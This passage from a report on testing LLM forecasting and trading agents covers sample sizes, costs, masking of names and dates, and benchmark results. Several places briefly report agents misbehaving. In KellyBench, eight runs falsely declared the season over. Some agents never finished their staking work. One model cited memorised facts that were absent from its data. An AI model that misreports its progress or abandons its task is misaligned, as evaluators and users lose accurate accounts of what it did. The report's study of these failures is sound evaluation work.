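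2(*p* − *b*)(*x* − *b*) = edge + (*p* − *b*)².

The second term can't be negative, so a model that beats the price makes money under this rule, and one that loses to the price might too. In the rate-cut example, where the price is 60%, the model's forecast is 80% and the true probability is 70%, the model has no edge. It buys 0.4 contracts for $0.24, and they are worth $0.28 on average, so its average profit is $0.04. A forecast has an edge only if it is closer to the truth than the price is, but it makes money on average whenever it is on the same side of the price as the truth.

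In the researchers' simulated trades, one version of GPT-5.5 earned 16.8% on the money it bet, even though its forecasts were (though not significantly) less accurate than the price. Returns depended heavily on the size of the bets. Claude Fable 5 earned 29.0% with the same bet-sizing rule but only about 2% with equal bets on every market. The simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed that the models' own orders wouldn't move them.

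Profit is a weaker requirement than an edge, so it can take less data to confirm. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right but differ from the price by 5 points would need about 620 independent one-contract bets, compared with 2,500 questions for the Brier score. But the profit would show only that the forecaster tended to pick the right side.

### Claims of real profits

Gu and colleagues tried their method with real money too. A Gemini 3 agent started with $200 on Kalshi and traded for 26 days in April and May 2026. It ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%, after paying $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

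If all bets are fair, the expected final balance equals the starting balance, so the chance of multiplying the money by at least *M* can't be more than 1/*M*. This agent's balance grew from 200 to 360.67, and the chance of gaining that much by luck is at most 200/360.67, or 55%. The gain alone is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

The agent's Sharpe ratio was 3.35, and the researchers give a 90% interval of 0.90 to 6.12. That interval looks too narrow, because the 1/√*T* formula gives a standard error of about 3.7 after 26 days, and so an interval of roughly −2.8 to 9.5. The researchers present the trial as a check that the method can work despite fees and thin markets, not as proof of a lasting advantage.

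Individual trades can show more about an agent's reasoning than its account balance does. In one live market, contracts paid out if the US oil reserve was still above 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large release of oil, so most traders expected a lower figure, and the agent had bet the same way. It then noticed that the official report used stock levels from 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the government had awarded the first contracts for the release only on the last Friday before the deadline. The agent switched sides, bought 81 contracts at $0.12 and sold them the next day at $0.87. The researchers selected this example, but anyone can check the agent's argument, which correctly explained why the market was wrong.

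Some companies claim much larger profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. By the same limit as before, the chance of making that much through fair bets is at most 1 in 57,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if the claim is accurate and nobody added money along the way. But nobody has published the account's records, and founders whose systems lost everything have less reason to share their results.

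Even a real profit of that size might not come from better judgment than the market's. Alexander suggests that AI systems benefit from speed and diligence, since they can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes too small to be worth a person's time. A trader needs to beat the price only in the markets it chooses, while a ForecastBench entrant has to answer every question. A system could therefore make money on Kalshi and still be less accurate than the price on average.

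Alexander also reports meeting people from FutureSearch who said they were beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that didn't depend on the market's direction. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a test on prediction markets that uses live prices and the orders actually available on Kalshi. The test only simulates investments, so it provides no record of real profits.

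These opportunities may not last. The founder with the $2 million told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy profits and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. Competition may increase, since the investing app Public announced in September 2026 that its customers could have AI agents trade on real-world events through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). If many of these agents run the same leading model, its edge will shrink as the price comes to reflect its forecasts.

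## How can a test gather enough samples?

The easiest way to get more samples from a live test is to score many short-term forecasts instead of a few trading accounts. Replaying old markets adds years of data in a few days, but a model may recall those years from training even when evaluators hide names and dates. Neither method exposes the model to new market conditions sooner.

### What a sample costs

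Researchers can't score a live forecast until the outcome is known, so every sample requires waiting. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded the state of 38,666 Polymarket markets during one week of February 2026. Only 5,097 had resolved by the time of scoring and had both news and a list of open orders.

The cost of model calls varies widely. Cheng and colleagues sent each model one prompt per market, and running a paid model on all 5,097 markets cost between $1.34 and $11.50. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), agents built their own statistical models and bet through a simulated football season. One run with a model of GPT-5.4's class cost about $2,000, or $17 per matchday.

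Data can cost money too. Wang used headlines from a licensed feed and doesn't redistribute them, so anyone repeating the test in full needs their own licence. Tests that use prediction markets save on staff, because the exchange decides who won. Organisers who write their own questions need people to settle disputes, such as whether a minister has resigned if they have announced it but are still in office.

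Real trading also puts capital at risk. Zhang and colleagues published enough figures about Prediction Arena's Kalshi contest for a rough budget. Six models traded $10,000 each for 57 days, and the software saved 5,444 snapshots, one after each round of decisions. The table's price per round comes from Bencsik and colleagues, whose short agent sessions cost an average of $0.27 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.00 with Claude Fable 5.1. The table's interest rate and salary are assumptions.

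| Item | Basis | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trading losses | Six accounts | $14,368 |
| Lost interest | $60,000 at 4% a year | $375 |
| Model calls | 5,444 rounds at $0.27 to $1.00 | $1,470 to $5,444 |
| Staff | One person at $10,000 a month | $18,700 |
| Total | | About $35,000 to $39,000 |

The models settled 700 positions between them, so each position cost at least $50. The test would have cost less with better traders, since trading losses are the largest item after the salary. The bill for model calls could be higher, because the slowest pace the paper describes, a round every 45 minutes, would have meant twice as many rounds.

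The 700 positions come to about 117 per model. With so few, even a forecaster who knew every true probability would need prices to be off by about 23 percentage points to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an edge. This assumes even odds and independent outcomes. The contest would have to run for ten months if prices were typically off by 10 points, and for more than three years if they were off by 5.

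Asking models for probabilities without having them trade costs far less. At $0.27 per forecast, six models could answer 2,500 questions each for about $4,000. This wouldn't show whether real orders go through or how much fees reduce returns, but a small trading account could measure those separately.

### Many forecasts instead of one portfolio

A trading test reduces all of a model's judgments to a single return each day. Evaluators could instead ask for a forecast on every stock and check whether the stocks it ranked higher did better. Grinold's relation, which investors call the fundamental law of active management, shows what they would gain:

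information ratio = IC × √*N*.

The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio, but for returns relative to a benchmark. IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and *N* is the number of independent forecasts per year.

The formula follows from measuring each bet's result in units of that bet's volatility. A forecaster that bets in proportion to its forecasts earns about IC units per bet on average, with a volatility of about 1. Over *N* independent bets, the expected total is *N* × IC and its volatility is √*N*. Dividing the expected total by its volatility gives IC × √*N*.

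Suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with outcomes, which is weak but could be valuable. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation requires about 15,500 independent forecasts (6.2 divided by the correlation squared). Collecting them would take about 300 years at one forecast a week, or 16 weeks if the model ranked 1,000 stocks every week and all the results were independent.

Forecasts for different stocks aren't independent samples, because stocks move together. If the model favours technology shares, one bad week for the sector makes hundreds of its forecasts look wrong at once. The formula for related questions in the previous section applies here too, and even a tiny average correlation between results greatly reduces the effective number of samples.

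| Average correlation between results | What 1,000 forecasts are worth | Weeks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 170 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 790 |

With a correlation of 0.01, a week's forecasts provide at most as much information as 100 independent ones, however many stocks the model ranks. Evaluators can lower the correlation by subtracting the movements of the market, the sector and common investment styles from each stock's return before scoring the forecasts.

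Wang's 9,101 scored trades give an idea of how much correlation remains. If a stock's five-day return relative to the index typically varies by 4%, the interval Wang reports is as wide as about 1,600 independent trades would produce. That many independent trades would still provide far more information than one account balance.

Forecasts can also overlap in time. Bencsik and colleagues' agents predicted returns over the next 20 trading days and made new predictions every day. A year of such forecasts has 252 sets of rankings but only about 13 separate 20-day periods. In a more extreme case, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) has a model place a simulated $1 bet every hour on an upcoming economic release. A week of betting on inflation produces 168 bets that all depend on one published number.

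Scoring every stock can also miss skill that is concentrated in a few. In Chen and Pu's test, the model's ratings did not correlate with returns across about 1,000 companies, yet its 20 highest-rated stocks did well. Evaluators who expect skill to be concentrated this way should say in advance that they will score the top 20.

### Shared questions, repeated runs and short waits

Giving all models the same questions removes much of the luck from a comparison. Suppose two models' Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average, and each model's score varies by 0.2 from one question to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs about 5,000 questions if they answer different ones, but only about 500 if they answer the same ones and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The comparison shows only which model is better, and both could still be less accurate than the market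 price.

Running each model several times with different random seeds reduces the error due to chance in its answers, but not the error due to chance in the market. If a model's annual return varies by 6 points because of the market and by 4.6 because of the seed, a single run has an error of 7.6 points. Averaging five runs reduces the error to 6.3 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 6.0.

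Bencsik and colleagues show that similar agents provide little extra market evidence. In one of their experiments, the daily results of eight Opus 5.5 agents had an average correlation of 0.81, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.2 independent agents. Doubling the number to sixteen at the same correlation would still provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent agents.

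Repeated runs are more useful for comparing models on the same history. Bencsik and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of one standard deviation between two models takes 17 runs of each, and that comparing all pairs of four models takes 27 runs of each. Running Opus 5.5 27 times would cost about $57 at the per-run cost of their own trading experiment, while running a model 27 times in KellyBench would cost $54,000 at $2,000 per run.

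Short-dated questions reduce the wait for results. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* introduces Polymarket-Sim, a live test that takes 30 questions a day from Polymarket events due to resolve the next day. The whole cycle takes two to three days. At that rate, a test collects 620 questions in three weeks and 2,500 in 12 weeks.

However, prices tend to be more accurate shortly before an event than months ahead. That leaves a forecaster less room to improve on them, and a smaller edge takes more questions to detect. A model that forecasts tomorrow's events well may also be bad at judging an election a year away. And 12 weeks of daily questions can easily fall within a single market regime.

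### Hiding names and dates

Replaying past market data avoids the wait, and hiding identities is the main way to keep a model from using its memory. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents trade shares in the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI300 index, with four levels of masking.

| Level | Company names | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright | Real | Real |
| Stock-blind | Hidden | Real |
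| Date-blind | Real | Hidden |
| Blinded | Hidden | Hidden |

A blinded run replaces company names and dates with codes such as "asset_0006" and "day_+12". When an agent looks up asset_0006, the harness translates the code, fetches the real data and puts the code back before returning the data. Each company keeps its code throughout a run and gets a new one in the next. The agents see only prices, trading volumes and statistics calculated from them, with no news or company accounts.

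Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of company names by giving the model Step-3.5-Flash only a list of companies and its account balance. The model traded when the list used real names but kept everything in cash when codes replaced them. In runs with price data and real names, it called the drinks company Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and cited a chipmaker's jump on a specific day in October, neither of which was in the data. It wrote only about returns, volatility and rankings when names and dates were hidden.

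Masking changed returns much less than it changed the explanations. Over ten periods of about 43 trading days, Step-3.5-Flash's median return was −2.1% with real names and dates and −1.8% without them. For GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, masking lowered the median return by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. Four models are too few to tell whether memory was helping them.

### Can models see through the mask?

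Zhu and colleagues gave ten models 200 masked samples each, exactly as an agent would see them, and asked which company and date each sample came from. The best models identified the company 3.0% of the time, against 0.3% by chance. Given five guesses, the best model included the right company 10.2% of the time, against 1.4% by chance. The models got both the company (in five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) in at most 1.5% of attempts.

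The researchers conclude that the mask effectively cuts a model off from its memory, but several of the identification rates, though low, are far above chance. GLM-5.1 got the date within seven trading days 16.0% of the time, against 1.9% for random guesses. An agent can benefit from knowing the date alone. The index rose 24% in one ten-week stretch of autumn 2024, so an agent that recognised those weeks could profit by buying almost anything.

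The attempts also used isolated samples. An agent in a long run sees the same codes for more than two years, so it can collect clues, and once it works out one date, it can work out all the others. Asking the agent to identify the companies and dates at the end of a complete run would be a stronger test.

### Results on Chinese shares

In the main test, ten models traded from January 2024 to April 10, 2026, with names and dates hidden. The table gives each model's median return over several seeds. Selection alpha is the return left after Zhu and colleagues subtracted the common movement of stocks and nine style factors, in percentage points over the whole period. A turnover of 10 means purchases and sales in a year added up to ten times the portfolio's value.

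| Model | Return | Selection alpha | Annual turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | −7.4 | 44 |
| CSI300 index | 36.9% | – | 0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | −13.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | −38.5 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | −43.0 | 73 |
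| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 | 85 |

Half of the models beat the index, some by a lot, but none had a meaningful positive alpha. Their gains came from the market and from investing styles such as buying stocks that had recently risen. The four worst models also traded the most. At the test's fees of 0.05% per purchase and 0.15% per sale, a turnover of 100 costs about 10% of a portfolio every year.

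Ordinary machine-learning models are a useful comparison because they can't have been trained on text about the test period. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 of them on market data up to 2022, and 14 beat the index. The best returned 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen. A good return in this market evidently didn't require an LLM or any memory of events.

The replay covered 548 trading days, 11 times as many as LiveTradeBench. The longer period reduces the standard error of a Sharpe ratio from 2.2 to about 0.7. The paper's estimates of how long three runs of one model take range from six hours to three days. A live test covering 548 trading days would take more than two years, and some of the models would probably no longer be available by the end.

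### Hiding the prices as well

Bencsik and colleagues hid more information than Zhu and colleagues did. They gave their agents no prices, only 178 statistics about each futures contract, with the values of each statistic sorted into ten bins. This rounding should make a period harder to recognise, but they didn't test whether a model could still recognise it.

In the trading part of the study, each agent built forecasting models and then went through four rounds, each covering about a year of data. It started with $10 of virtual money and decided before each round how much to stake on its forecasts. It never saw the outcomes it was predicting. With the same prompts, Opus 5.5 agents returned 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 agents 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 2.2%. None of the agents beat the 28.2% return of a benchmark model built by the platform's staff.

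The repeated runs let the researchers work out where the gaps came from. Of the 18-point gap between Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, better forecasting models accounted for about 12.6 points, missed rounds for 4.8, and staking decisions for only 0.6. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a stake, a result that depends more on whether they kept working than on how well they forecast.

Using four rounds also revealed a mistake that a single test period would have rewarded. Agents could first check their forecasts on a practice year, in which the usual patterns happened to reverse. Eight agents reversed their forecasts in response, and 24 of their 25 reversed stakes lost money.

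Hiding this much information narrows the task. An agent that sees only binned statistics can't use news or knowledge of a company, so the study measures how well LLMs build statistical models. The payouts reward originality as well as accuracy, so they are a poor guide to investment returns.

### A season of football bets

KellyBench gets its samples from sport, where similar events repeat every week. Agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. They receive past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, with new results added after each matchday. They can bet on who wins or on whether a match has more than 2.5 goals. The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so random bets would lose about 5% of the money staked.

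Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. Each model lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

KellyBench doesn't hide the teams or the dates, and the season ended before the training cutoffs of all five models. The agents have no internet access and are instructed to follow a statistical model instead of their intuition. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, then said it had to rely on its model. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents used such memories. They plan a live version for when models start doing well.

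As with FINSABER, the losses are more convincing than profits would have been, because remembering past results should mostly help a model. A future model could profit on the same season by remembering the scores.

Grady and colleagues also got more information from each run by grading the agents' work itself. They consulted people from betting funds to write a 52-point marking scheme, which covers, for example, whether an agent treats newly promoted teams differently. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score of the five models, 26.5%, while a person with two years' experience of football modelling scored 73.1%. That person made a 5.1% profit, but on only 39 bets, and had a 38% chance of losing money by their own model's estimate.

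These grades depend less on luck than a final balance does, and some failures can be identified without grading. In eight runs, the agent declared the season over before it had ended. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for sizing its bets, never used it, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on one match. But the marking scheme is biased toward methods that its authors consider good.

### Stored snapshots of live markets

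PolyBench saves what a trader could have seen in a live market, then has models make simulated trades on that record later. Each snapshot contains a market's rules, news and open orders at one moment. If a model orders more contracts than the cheapest seller offers, it pays the next seller's higher price for the rest. Two of the seven models made money. MiMo-V2-Flash earned 17.6% on the money it invested, and Gemini-3-Flash earned 6.2%.

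The test has 5,097 usable markets, but they all come from the same week and from no more than 2,093 events. Cheng and colleagues don't calculate Brier scores because they say these markets lack a reliable reference probability. But a Brier score needs only a forecast and an outcome, so they could have got more information from the same predictions.

The PolyBench repository has the snapshots and code for download, so the test is easy to repeat. The benchmark can be "contamination-proof", as the paper calls it, only for models trained before the markets resolved in February 2026. Masking names wouldn't help much with newer models, because a question about who will win the World Cup makes no sense without names.

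*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) simulates trading in more detail by replaying a continuous stream of orders and trades from Kalshi and charging Kalshi's fees. The release contains only four episodes, so the test is better for finding faults in an agent than for measuring its skill.

### Replay first, then confirm live

A live test can be small if a replay has already narrowed the field. Suppose an organiser wants to test 20 forecasting systems. Two forecast the true probabilities in markets where prices are off by 5 points, and the other 18 have no edge. All 20 first answer 1,800 stored questions, enough for a system with an edge to pass 80% of the time and one without to pass 10%. On average, 1.6 of the good systems and 1.8 of the others go on to a live test of 2,500 new questions, where a system with no edge has the usual 5% chance of passing by luck.

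The table compares this plan with testing everything live, at 30 questions a day and $0.27 per answer. It assumes even odds and independent questions. The last row shows the results if half of the systems without an edge pass the replay from memory.

| Plan | Live days | Model calls | Real edges found | False ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All live, 5% chance of passing by luck | 83 | $13,500 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
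| All live, 0.5% chance | 156 | $25,000 | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Replay, then live | 83 | $12,000 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| Replay with memory, then live | 83 | $17,000 | 1.3 | 0.45 |

The combined plan produces as few false results as the strict live test, in about half the time and for half the money. It misses a few more good systems because each has to pass twice. Memory raises the cost and the number of false results, but that number is still only half that of the live test with a 5% threshold.

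Both stages need the same kind of task. Stored questions would suit a system that forecasts events, while a stock picker could start with a masked replay of several years and then rank the same stocks live. The live stage can show real company names because the outcomes haven't happened yet, so the model can't remember them. Running that stage both with and without names would show how much useful knowledge the mask removes.

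The live stage needs the safeguards from earlier sections: rules published in advance, sealed forecasts and an older open-weight model for comparison. Testers could also trade a small account with real money to check fees and failed orders, without counting the results toward the ranking.

Eighty-three days may still cover only one market regime. An organiser who wants to know whether an edge lasts has to keep the chosen systems running, perhaps on fewer questions a day, until the regime has changed at least once.
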